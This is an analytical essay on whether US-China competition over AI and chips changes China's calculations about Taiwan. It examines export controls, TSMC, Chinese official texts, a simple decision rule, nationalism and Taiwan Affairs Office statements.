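# Does AI competition affect China's decisions about Taiwan?

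## What would it mean for AI competition to affect Beijing's decisions?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people across the Taiwan Strait from mainland China. The People's Republic of China claims the island but has never governed it. Taiwan's factories make most of the chips used in the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the United States and China are competing for the lead in AI. Some analysts argue that this competition makes a war over Taiwan more likely. Others answer that Beijing bases its decisions about Taiwan on political and military considerations that have little to do with AI, and that US AI policy therefore barely changes the risk.

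### Taiwan, its chips and the export controls

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. Japan ruled Taiwan as a colony from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of the mainland, took over. Four years later the Communists won the mainland and the defeated government retreated to the island. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and since 2000 two parties have taken turns in the presidency, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Taiwan* (2026). The current president, Lai Ching-te, belongs to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing calls separatist. The rival Kuomintang (KMT) favours closer ties with the mainland. Beijing calls bringing Taiwan under its rule "reunification". China's leader, Xi Jinping, says he will strive for it peacefully but "will never promise to renounce the use of force".

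Since 1979 US presidents have avoided saying whether they would defend Taiwan against an attack, a policy diplomats call strategic ambiguity. That year the United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain its own capacity to resist force against the island. *Confrontation over Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the act does not oblige the United States to fight. In polls over the past five years, about half of Taiwanese expected American soldiers to come and about half did not, ABC News reported in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026). President Donald Trump has added to the doubt. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he said he was not looking to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war, and described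 a stalled $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as "a very good negotiating chip". A month later his secretary of state told Congress that US policy on Taiwan was not changing.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips. It builds them to the designs of other firms, including Nvidia, the American designer of most leading AI chips. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that factories in Taiwan produce about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs.

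TSMC is building several chip factories, or fabs, in Arizona. The first was ramping up production of 4-nanometre chips in July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second should begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips, a newer generation, in the second half of 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date for it, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). So for some years, a war in the Taiwan Strait would still cut American AI companies off from most of their hardware.

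China has already lost much of its own access to advanced chips because of US export controls, which restrict sales of the chips and the tools used to make them. The Commerce Department announced the first broad set on 7 October 2022 to limit China's ability to obtain or make advanced computing chips, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). The rules also cover chips that foreign firms make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC too. Washington tightened them in 2023 and 2024, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

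Since then the United States has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. In August 2025 the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had modified to fit the rules, in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, for a 25% cut. A January 2026 rule replaced the near-automatic refusal of such sales with case-by-case review (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls again with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training AI models on American chips in other countries' data centres (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A test of whether chip policy affects Beijing's decisions can therefore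 look at both kinds of change.

### The two views, and why the dispute matters

On the political-drivers view, Beijing's decisions about Taiwan depend on nationalism, the Communist Party's legitimacy, Taiwanese politics and military readiness, and AI competition adds little or nothing. The best argument for this view is that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and its interest does not depend on any economic gain from the island, as Sherry Hsiao argued in September 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Hsiao also notes that Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to bar firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made in foreign fabs, including TSMC's. A government that wanted Taiwan for its chips would be unlikely to consider reducing its own AI industry's reliance on them.

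That is a good reply to the claim that Beijing wants the fabs for itself, but not to the claim that it might want to keep their output from the United States. If anything, China would lose less by cutting off the supply if it no longer needed Taiwan's chips.

On the AI-link view, AI competition gives Beijing a further reason to act against Taiwan, or changes when it would act. This can be true even if nationalism and party legitimacy are Beijing's main motives, and the view's careful defenders do not claim that chips matter more. Those political motives have existed since 1949 and China has still not invaded the main island, so something must be holding Beijing back, whether poor odds of success, the harm a war would do to China, or the hope of a better outcome later. AI could change any of these. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), for instance, accept in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning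 Into a Target* that politics will weigh most, but think that fear of an insurmountable American lead could push Beijing to act sooner.

Much of the interest in this question comes from a wider argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

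Critics of racing reply that it could start a war. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite a war game about a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Strait more likely to escalate into war.

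Taiwan matters a good deal to that argument. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, though they do not rule it out. A war over Taiwan is easier to imagine, since Xi openly keeps force as an option and the United States arms the island against it. If the political-drivers view is right, the case against racing loses its most plausible path to war and has to rely on its other concerns, such as careless safety work and loss of control over the AI. If the AI-link view is right, anyone who proposes a national AGI project or tighter chip controls should account for some added risk of war.

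### Four decisions

The claim that AI affects Beijing's decisions on Taiwan can mean at least four things, because Beijing has to decide whether it wants the island, whether to use force to get it, when, and how.

AI almost certainly makes no difference to the first decision. The most confident statements of the political-drivers view are about this decision, so they leave open whether AI affects others, such as when to act. A family may want a house for thirty years and buy one when mortgage rates fall. The rates didn't make them want a house, but they did affect when they bought it.

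Beijing's decision whether to use force depends on its chances of success and its likely losses as well as on how much it wants Taiwan, so AI could affect the decision through any of these. It could also push the timing in either direction. Beijing might see a reason to move early if it expected the Arizona fabs to end America's dependence on Taiwan, or to wait if it expected its own chip industry to catch up, since a war would then hurt it less.

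Beijing could invade Taiwan, blockade it, or apply pressure short of war, and different AI motives favor different options. China would need soldiers on the island to seize working fabs, but a blockade could keep chips from the United States by stopping ships and aircraft from leaving. Pressure short of war does neither, but it takes little effort and China already applies it every day, with air and naval patrols around the island that ABC News mentions in *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Beijing could step up those patrols within days of a new US chip rule. If AI policy provokes China at all, the reaction would probably appear first in this kind of pressure.

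### A rule for weighing a small motive

A little arithmetic helps to sort these claims. Suppose that Beijing attacks when

pV − C > W

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is the value to Beijing of controlling Taiwan. C is the harm Beijing suffers from the war, whether it wins or loses, through deaths, lost trade and danger to the party's rule. W is the value of waiting, which includes the hope of a peaceful settlement and a stronger military later. W can be negative if Beijing thinks its chances of gaining control of Taiwan are shrinking.

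Real leaders do not decide this way, and national pride may not have a price. The use of the rule is that it forces anyone with a theory to say which term moves. The political drivers fit in easily. Nationalism and party legitimacy make V large, military readiness sets p, and an election in Taiwan can raise or lower W. AI could come in at four points:

- Capturing the fabs would add to V, provided that they still worked under Chinese control.
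- Denying chips to the United States could add to V, if Beijing counts an American loss as one of the gains from control. It could instead lower W, if Beijing fears that the American lead will grow while it waits. An analyst has to take care not to count the same fear twice.
- Losing access to Taiwan's chips would add to C. This is part of the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island. US export controls shrink this cost, since a China that cannot buy the chips has less to lose. Sales of the H200, which comes from fabs in Taiwan, put some of it back.
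- A changed US commitment would move both p and C. Hsiao argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. If that makes the United States readier to fight, p falls, C rises and an attack becomes less likely. Once American fabs can meet American demand, the effect could reverse.

Some of these effects make war more likely and others make it less likely, and a US policy can trigger several at once. It is therefore unclear whether they raise or lower the risk of war overall.

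The size of the effect is a separate question, which this example illustrates with invented numbers. Suppose p is 0.5, V is 100 and W is 0, and AI competition adds 10 to V. The table gives the value of pV − C for a war with a high C and for one with a lower C.

| | Expensive war (C = 70) | Cheaper war (C = 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI motive (V = 100) | −20 | −2 |
| With the AI motive (V = 110) | −15 | +3 |
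| Beijing's decision | Waits in both cases | Waits without it, attacks with it |

In the more damaging war, Beijing would attack only if V, the total value of control, exceeded 140. V is 110 with the AI motive and 100 without it, so the motive doesn't change the decision. In the less damaging war the threshold is 104, and the same 10 points are enough to make Beijing attack. The AI motive is one eleventh of V in both cases, but it affects the decision only when V is close to the threshold. Showing that politics matters most therefore doesn't settle whether AI matters.

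The effect of AI competition also depends on which part of Beijing's calculation it changes. Beijing gets V only if it wins, so at even odds, adding 10 points to V makes attacking only 5 points more attractive relative to waiting. Taking 10 points off the expected harm from war, or off the value of waiting, adds the full 10. On these numbers, a fear that time is running out would push Beijing toward war twice as strongly as an equally large desire for the fabs.

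If Beijing were near the threshold for attacking, an arms sale or a speech in Taipei could tip the decision as easily as AI competition could, and a purge of Chinese generals could tip it back. Supporting the AI-link view therefore requires evidence that Beijing is close enough to attacking for small motives to matter, and that AI pushes it towards war rather than away from it.

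## Why does Beijing want Taiwan, and when does it say it would use force?

Since 1993, Chinese leaders have publicly stated several times why they want Taiwan and what would make them use force. These statements are not a reliable record of what Xi privately thinks, because officials write them partly to frighten Taipei and Washington, and a government that wanted Taiwan's chip factories would be unlikely to say so. But they also commit the party in front of its own people, so they are worth checking for signs that AI has entered Beijing's reasoning about Taiwan.

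### The texts from 1993 to 2022

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its first white paper on Taiwan, *The Taiwan Question and “Reunification” of China*, in August 1993. It gave a historical reason for wanting the island. Foreign powers had invaded and humiliated China, Japan had taken Taiwan in 1895, and the nation's trauma would not heal until the island came back. The cabinet blamed the Kuomintang for starting the civil war that left Taiwan separate, and blamed the United States still more because President Truman had sent the Seventh Fleet in June 1950 to prevent an attack on the island. It wrote only briefly about force, saying that a sovereign state may use any means it deems necessary, including military ones, and that Beijing did not owe any foreigner a commitment about which it would use. The policy chapter does not list conditions for using force. The paper mentions technology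 mainly in the form of weapons, such as the 150 F-16 fighters that Washington had agreed to sell Taiwan the year before.

Beijing issued its next white paper in February 2000, shortly before Taiwanese voters chose a successor to President Lee Teng-hui. Beijing was at odds with Lee, who had said in July 1999 that the two sides had "special state to state relations". The PRC State Council's *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue* lists three events that would force Beijing to take drastic measures: the separation of Taiwan from China under any name, a foreign invasion and occupation of the island, and a refusal by Taiwan to negotiate reunification "sine die" (indefinitely). The third could happen without Taiwan taking any action. The technology that worried Beijing was again military: advanced foreign arms, and a regional missile defence system that Taiwan hoped to join.

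Five years later the National People's Congress, China's legislature, turned the threat into a statute. Chen Shui-bian, Taiwan's first DPP president, had declared that there was one country on each side of the Strait. The National People’s Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) describes the dispute as a leftover of the civil war, and its Article 8 provides for "non-peaceful means" in any of these cases:

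- separatists bring about the fact of Taiwan's secession from China
- major incidents occur that would entail secession
- the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted"

The 2005 Anti-Secession Law dropped foreign occupation from Beijing's list of conditions for using force. It also replaced Taiwan's refusal to negotiate with a much vaguer condition, that the possibilities for peaceful reunification have been exhausted. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decide when that point has come, without a court ruling or a vote, and report their decision to the legislature's standing committee.

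The Chinese text of Article 8 of the Anti-Secession Law uses the word 得, which in legal drafting normally means "may", although the English version says the state "shall" use non-peaceful means. If it means "may" here, Beijing could do nothing after a Taiwanese declaration of independence and still comply with its own law. It could also decide at any time that the possibilities for peaceful reunification were exhausted. The law mentions science and technology only once, in Article 6, in a list of fields for friendly exchange that also includes health and sports.

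Beijing has since also cited the law to discourage foreigners from deepening their ties with Taiwan, and did so again in June 2024 when it announced rules for punishing advocates of independence as criminals, according to *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

In his January 2019 *Speech at the Meeting Marking the 40th Anniversary*, Xi (2019) began his case for reunification with the Opium War of 1840 and called the continued separation "a wound left by history". He said Beijing kept the option of force for use against outside interference and a tiny number of separatists. Much of the speech was about integration. Xi wanted a common market, and water, electricity, gas and bridge links from Fujian province to Kinmen and Matsu, small islands just off the Chinese coast that Taiwan governs. He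 also assured other countries that reunification would not harm their economic interests in Taiwan, but he did not mention the world's chip supply there, where it would have fit naturally.

The PRC State Council's *The Taiwan Question and China’s “Reunification” in the New Era* (2022), its third white paper on Taiwan, came out in August, within a week of a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. It repeats the earlier papers' goal of reunification and their reasons for it, but accuses Washington more angrily of using Taiwan to "contain" China. It says Beijing would resort to force if separatists or "external forces" ever crossed its red lines, which it does not define. It also offers Taiwan worse terms, omitting a promise in the State Council's 1993 and 2000 papers that Beijing would station neither troops nor officials on the island after reunification.

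This white paper also comes closest to discussing chips. The State Council said that China's growing "technological strength" helps hold separatists back, and predicted that Taiwan would have steadier supply chains after reunification. Neither remark gives technology as a reason for wanting the island.

Xi refused to renounce force in his speech to the party congress two months later, on 16 October 2022. He again said that the threat was aimed at outside forces and a few separatists, Xinhua (2022) reported. He added, to long applause, that reunification "must be realized", according to Radio Free Asia (2022). The United States had announced its first broad chip controls nine days before the speech. In the same report to the congress, Xi discussed AI in the part on the economy, separately from Taiwan, as one of several industries that should become new engines of growth.

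### The newest plan and the warning to Trump

China's legislature approved the country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. Song Tao, who heads the Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body in charge of Taiwan policy, said the plan will build conditions for reunification and advance it "more vigorously" (Li, *New five-year plan to advance reunification efforts*, 2026). The measures that the office's spokesman then described were peaceful. He promised economic cooperation across the Strait and more opportunities for Taiwanese people and firms (Xinhua, *Mainland outlines measures to boost cross-Strait integration in next five years*, 2026).

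The plan's opening pages on the state of the world may be more informative. *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (Marcrum, 2026) compares the final text with the party's October 2025 draft. Both versions list a new technological revolution among the changes that give China favourable conditions. The final version describes almost everything else more negatively, and adds that the uncertainty and instability of China's surroundings have markedly increased.

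Marcrum attributes the change mostly to the United States, citing two new American strategy documents and the interventions in Venezuela in January 2026 and Iran in February, but not chip controls. Marcrum suggests that Beijing could retreat into its own region, or could take advantage of a distracted United States to press its aims around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. One reason it might press its aims is that American forces fired hundreds of Patriot air-defence missiles in the first weeks of the Iran war, far more than factories could replace, and Taiwan is waiting for the same kind of missile. This argument is about timing and does not depend on AI.

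Xi's most recent prominent warning came at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Before Trump had left the hall, Chinese state media reported that Xi had told him Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries and that mishandling it could lead to conflict, as Sherry Hsiao recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations. Xi did not say what would count as mishandling it. The two governments also agreed that month on the importance of AI safety measures, which led to plans for their first official talks on AI. At least in public, Beijing warned of conflict over Taiwan but not over AI.

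### What the silence about AI is worth

Beijing does not cite chips or AI as a reason for wanting Taiwan, or as grounds for using force, in the white papers, the law or Xi's speeches. Defenders of the political-drivers view can fairly cite this, but most of these texts are too old to be strong evidence. Those from 1993, 2000 and 2005 show that Beijing wanted Taiwan before there was an AI race, so they could not have mentioned one. Even the 2022 white paper came out before the first broad chip controls and before ChatGPT. Only Xi's congress speech, the new plan and the May warning come from a time when AI could have featured, and they are a small sample.

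Beijing's silence about chips is weak evidence about its private motives, because it would have good reason to stay quiet even if it wanted them. Its legal case is that Taiwan is a domestic matter left over from a civil war. Saying that China needed the island's factories, or needed to deny them to Americans, would make its claim look like an attempt to seize resources.

These texts are better evidence about triggers. If Chinese leaders thought they might go to war over American chip controls or an American push for AGI, they would have every reason to tell Washington, because a threat can only deter people who have heard it. They have issued such warnings about Taiwanese independence for decades. They have not added AI policy to their red lines in any of these texts, though the chip controls date from October 2022. They might stay silent if they were planning a surprise attack to cripple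 American AI, but that is a much stronger claim than the general idea that chip controls provoke China, and it needs its own evidence.

### How nationalism and legitimacy are supposed to work

The party teaches that China suffered a "century of humiliation" from the Opium War to the Communist victory of 1949. It justifies ruling alone partly on the grounds that it ended this humiliation. Taiwan undermines this account because Japan took the island from a weakened China, and the government that lost the civil war still exists there under its old name, the Republic of China. Beijing got Hong Kong back from Britain in 1997 and Macao from Portugal in 1999, which makes Taiwan's continued separation more conspicuous.

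Xi's answer to humiliation is "national rejuvenation", his term for China's return to wealth and power. The party aims to complete it by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. The State Council calls reunification indispensable to rejuvenation. A Chinese leader who let Taiwan go permanently would therefore fail by the party's own standard, and rivals inside the party could use that failure to remove him.

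This account convincingly explains why Beijing might fight after a declaration of independence, even if it expected to do badly. It explains much less convincingly why Beijing would attack if Taiwan's status had not changed. The party has gone 77 years without Taiwan and has become far more powerful in that time, while a failed invasion would be a new and self-inflicted humiliation. In the rule for weighing motives, legitimacy therefore increases both V, the value of control, and C, the harm that a war could do.

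The official version of history gives Beijing a reason to be patient. Xi argued in 2019 that the Taiwan question arose because China was weak and will end when China is strong again, which implies that Beijing's position improves as China grows stronger. The State Council made the same point by noting that the mainland's economy grew from about 7 times the size of Taiwan's in 1980 to 22 times in 2021. A government that believes this can wait, though its belief could fade if China's growth stalled or if Taiwan drifted away regardless. A long American lead in AI might also weaken it. But the comparison Beijing published was with Taiwan, which is not a serious rival to China in building AI models.

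Xi's personal legacy is the only one of Beijing's motives with a time limit. Hsiao writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that Xi has tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under party rule in his lifetime. Official texts are weaker evidence of urgency. Xi said in 2019 that the two sides should not pass their political differences down from generation to generation, and the State Council repeated the line in 2022, but he had said much the same to a Taiwanese envoy in 2013. No text sets a date for reunification, and 2027 is a goal for military readiness. Still, Xi is 73 and would be 96 in 2049, the official deadline for national rejuvenation. If he wants the credit himself, his age could push him to act earlier than the party otherwise would. That pressure has nothing to do with AI, although a leader who already felt short of time might be more easily alarmed by an American breakthrough.

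### A claim that began in the 1940s

The white papers assert that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, but the American political scientist Alan Wachman found in his book *Why Taiwan?* that Chinese leaders did not always say so. Michael Turton, a Taipei Times columnist, summarises Wachman's evidence in The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant*. Between the world wars, both the Kuomintang and the Communists were largely indifferent to the island. Their leaders' comments, their publications for young people and government intelligence reports treated it as outside China's traditional territory and assumed that its people would one day have their own state. That changed from 1942, after Japan's attack on the United States had made Japan's defeat likely and Chinese leaders began to consider which territories they might recover. The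 Kuomintang rewrote the national history to include Taiwan, and the Communists kept the new version when they took power.

Beijing disputes this. According to the State Council, the Communist Party adopted the goal of reuniting Taiwan with China soon after its founding in 1921. As evidence, the State Council cites a 15 May 1937 interview in which Mao Zedong told the American journalist Nym Wales that victory over Japan must include the liberation of Taiwan.

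The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mao spoke to Nym Wales of Taiwan's "liberation", which leaves open who would govern the island after the Japanese left. He had been more specific in 1936, when Edgar Snow interviewed him for *Red Star Over China*. Mao told Snow that China would help the Koreans win independence from Japan if they wanted it, and that the same applied to Taiwan. Together, the two interviews fit Wachman's account better than the cabinet's.

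China's leaders made the claim within a few years, when the war changed what they could hope to get, so it is not a permanent feature of Chinese civilisation. Leaders could in principle change it, though this would be much harder now that it is in the 1982 constitution and the 2005 law and generations of Chinese have learned it at school.

Turton concludes that TSMC is irrelevant, because Beijing would claim the island just as firmly if the company disappeared. He is surely right about the claim. But the history he relies on, Wachman's, suggests that strategic circumstances can affect Chinese policy on Taiwan. Wachman argues that Chinese leaders came to care about the island because of what a hostile power could do with it. If a great-power war could create the claim in the 1940s, a great-power contest over AI might strengthen it today. That is only a possibility, and Wachman, writing in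 2007, offers no evidence for it.

### Gehrke's account: the rival court

In *How Taiwan Activates Beijing's Chosen Fear*, Gehrke (2026) accepts the usual explanations for Beijing's interest in Taiwan, including semiconductors, but thinks they cannot explain why that interest is so intense. Strategic calculation alone would not lead a nuclear power with the world's second-largest economy to treat an island of 23 million people as a permanent crisis.

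Gehrke attributes Beijing's desire for Taiwan to a lesson the party has taken from three thousand years of dynasties, which he calls the fragmentation pattern. In this pattern, the losers of a fallen dynasty set up a rival court at the edge of the realm and go on claiming the whole, until they reconquer the centre or the centre destroys them. The Eastern Jin ruled from Nanjing for more than a century after losing the north, and Ming loyalists fought on for nearly twenty years after the Manchus took Beijing. The white papers omit a close precedent on Taiwan itself, where a family of Ming loyalists ruled part of the island from 1662 until the Manchu dynasty conquered it in 1683.

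The pattern frightens the party because of the Mandate of Heaven, the ancient idea that a ruler keeps the right to govern only while he governs well. Gehrke compares the mandate to a performance standard and says the clearest sign of failure was the break-up of the realm, so a dynasty that tolerated a rival court had failed. Gehrke doesn't think history really works this way, and cites research showing that China was never destined to be a single state. The party chose this reading of the past because it was useful, and now cannot easily drop it.

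He concludes that threats to make a war more harmful to China may not deter Beijing. Such threats work on a government that weighs the harm of war against a tolerable peace. If the party believes that inaction itself endangers its survival, peace no longer looks tolerable. W, the value of waiting in the rule for weighing motives, would then be negative, and Beijing might attack even if it expected to lose more than it gained.

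Beijing's own documents count against this theory. If the party feared a rival claimant to the whole of China, it should have been most alarmed when Taiwan's government still claimed the mainland, and relieved when that claim faded. It has reacted in nearly the opposite way. In 2000 the State Council wrote approvingly of the decades when Taipei insisted that there was only one China, and called this a common understanding between the two sides. It directed its anger at Lee Teng-hui, who wanted to be treated as the head of a separate state. The Anti-Secession Law likewise threatens force if Taiwan leaves China, and has no provision about Taiwan trying to rule China.

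The part of Gehrke's argument about unity still holds, because a dynasty that loses territory has also failed. But this makes it a version of the ordinary argument from legitimacy, with the same trouble explaining timing. The party has lived with a government in Taipei since 1949. If the party had found inaction unbearable, it would probably have attacked by now, or at least tried to.

### What people on the mainland think

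People who explain Beijing's policy by nationalism usually assume that the Chinese public would punish a leader who was soft on Taiwan. For *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan* (2023), Adam Y. Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed 1,824 people across mainland China in late 2020 and early 2021, asking separately about each of several policies. Fifty-five percent supported a war to take all of Taiwan, and about a third opposed it.

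Most respondents approved of full-scale war, but they could approve of more than one policy, and milder ones had about as much support. These included economic sanctions, limited military action and keeping things as they were until conditions improved. Only about 1% rejected every option except full-scale war. Those who disliked the use of force worried about deaths, the economy, China's reputation and possible US intervention.

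A newer survey, *Sovereignty, Security, and U.S.-China Relations* (Carter Center and Emory University, 2025), found that just over half of Chinese respondents agreed at least somewhat that the Taiwan problem should not be resolved by force under any circumstances. Unless opinion changed sharply in the roughly four years between the surveys, many people will endorse either war or peace, depending on which one the question asks about.

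People in an authoritarian state may not answer such questions honestly, though it isn't obvious which way fear would bias their answers. The official position is that peaceful reunification comes first and force remains an option, so a cautious respondent could repeat either half of it. Still, the surveys suggest that Xi could probably rally most of the public behind a war, but that the public isn't pushing him into one and would accept continued waiting. Public nationalism therefore makes a war possible but explains little about when it would start.

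### Would Xi start a war to distract from trouble at home?

The theory of diversionary war would explain when Beijing might use force. In this theory, leaders whose hold on power is threatened start conflicts abroad because people tend to rally round their government against an outside enemy, and because a leader who expects to lose power anyway has little to lose by taking the risk. China has had years of falling property prices and high youth unemployment, so some commentators worry that Xi will start a conflict over Taiwan if the economy gets bad enough.

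The best evidence against this comes from *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), in which M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes with its neighbours since 1949. China offered concessions in 17 of them, and it tended to do so when the government felt insecure at home, which is when the theory implies it should have become more aggressive. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, it settled with Burma and Nepal. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, it made deals with the Soviet Union and others. Beijing needed quiet borders and its neighbours' help to control unrest, and it was often willing to accept less than half of the disputed land to get them.

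In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Fravel also looked for diversionary war where one would most expect it, in two standard examples, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. He found little sign that domestic trouble drove either invasion. Both governments were mainly reacting to setbacks in their disputes over the islands.

None of China's 17 compromises was over Taiwan, which limits what we can infer from them. Giving up Taiwan would threaten the party's story about itself in a way that giving up a strip of mountain on the Burmese border doesn't. So Fravel's record shows that Beijing doesn't generally start wars to distract its people, but it doesn't rule out an exception for the one territory that most Chinese care about. Invading Taiwan would also be a poor choice of distraction, because a leader looking for one wants a quick and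 fairly safe success, and an invasion would be about the riskiest operation available to him. A clash over a reef would get the same headlines with less risk.

Fravel's *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2007) argues instead that China has used force over territory mostly when it thought its position in a particular dispute was getting worse. The crises over Taiwan in the 1950s and in 1995–96 fit this, since each time Beijing saw growing American support as a step towards the island's permanent separation. The theory could explain when AI competition might lead China to use force against Taiwan, but only if Beijing believed that falling behind in AI was weakening its position in that dispute.

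### What an old goal can and cannot explain

Beijing wanted Taiwan long before TSMC was founded in 1987, and the Communists were already planning to take the island in 1949. Since then, Beijing has shelled Kinmen, stopped shelling it, opened trade, fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and welcomed Taiwanese investors. Its goal stayed the same throughout, so the goal cannot explain why its policy changed. If war came in 2029, the explanation would likewise have to include something that had changed.

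Anyone who blames AI also has to show that AI is what changed. The political-drivers view starts with an advantage here, because the changes Beijing has publicly said matter to it are mostly political: a declaration of independence, a new constitution, or a foreign power taking Taiwan's side.

But the list includes American behaviour. The State Council has said that China turned to peaceful reunification in 1979 because Taiwan's government at the time still held that there was one China, and because the United States had just recognised Beijing as China's government. By Beijing's own account, then, its choice between peace and force has depended partly on US policy for decades.

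AI could therefore influence a Chinese decision to use force even if no Chinese document mentioned it. Suppose a future US president formally promised to defend Taiwan because the United States needed the island's chips for AI. Beijing would treat the promise as foreign interference, and might conclude that the possibilities for peaceful reunification were "completely exhausted". If it then went to war, it would sincerely explain its decision in terms of sovereignty and the civil war. A historian who relied on that explanation would not learn that AI had prompted the American promise.

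## What do Chinese officials and scholars say about Taiwan's chips and AI?

Beijing issues white papers and laws on Taiwan years apart, and most are too old to mention the AI race. The Taiwan Affairs Office, however, holds regular press briefings, where reporters have asked repeatedly about TSMC and AI chips since early 2025. Those questions have given Beijing many chances to connect AI with the use of force. Chinese scholars speak more loosely than spokespeople, and at least one prominent economist has explicitly made that connection.

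How much we can learn from a remark depends on who makes it. A spokesperson's answer is official policy, because the spokesperson's office belongs to the State Council. State newspapers and scholars at state institutes produce what might be called licensed commentary, which the party permits and sometimes encourages but which doesn't commit the government to anything. Private opinion, including what officials say only to each other, would be the most revealing, but outsiders see very little of it.

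### The Taiwan Affairs Office on chips

The Taiwan Affairs Office usually complains that the DPP is giving away Taiwan's best industry. On 26 March 2025, after TSMC announced a bigger investment in the United States, a reporter asked about fears that the company would leave Taiwan altogether. Spokesman Chen Binhua called TSMC "a fat piece of meat on the chopping block" and said the DPP was happy to see it turn into "USMC", according to Global Times' *Taiwan affairs office responds to TSMC's US investment push* (2025). China Daily, a state newspaper, made the same argument that day. Zhang and Shi (2025), in *Hollowing out of TSMC not beneficial for Taiwan*, described the chip industry as a "protection fee" that might not protect Taiwan.

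Nine months later, on 24 December 2025, the spokesman Peng Qing'en criticized a supply-chain summit in the United States. He said that Beijing opposed the United States giving separatists a stage, and that a "democratic supply chain" went against market principles (Xinhua's *Lai Ching-te criticized for selling out Taiwan's competitive industries* (2025)). Washington had just launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly governments that aims to secure the supply of chips. Taiwan takes part but has not signed the group's declaration (China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026)).

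The complaint has hardly changed since. On 8 July 2026, Chen Binhua called TSMC's American investment the DPP's "token of allegiance" to Washington (Global Times, *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries*, 2026). On 2 December, responding to reports that TSMC might spend $22.6 billion on chip plants in Texas, his colleague Zhu Fenglian said the DPP was both a willing pawn in an American effort to use Taiwan to contain China and a cash machine for American manufacturing (黄 and 张, *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台” 牺牲台产业利益*, 2026).

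Spokespeople also say that China will manage without foreign technology, most often when the question is about keeping chips from China. In June 2026 foreign media reported that Taiwan might make it a crime to export AI chips to the mainland without permission. Chen Binhua replied on 17 June that such a step would show the DPP "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for independence, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). In the Chinese version, which is harsher, he says that the DPP has taken leave of its senses. He added that the mainland was making one breakthrough after another in chips and AI, and that Taiwan would only damage its own industry.

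Taiwan's economics ministry later said it would follow US policy and restrict AI chip exports further. Zhang Han, another spokesperson for the office, answered on 21 October that outside blockades had never held back China's progress and never would, according to *国台办：民进党当局强推两岸“脱钩断链”注定失败* (尚 and 陆, 2026). Zhu Fenglian said almost the same on 4 November. Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026) added statistics to her remarks, including a 146% rise in China's AI computing capacity over the past year.

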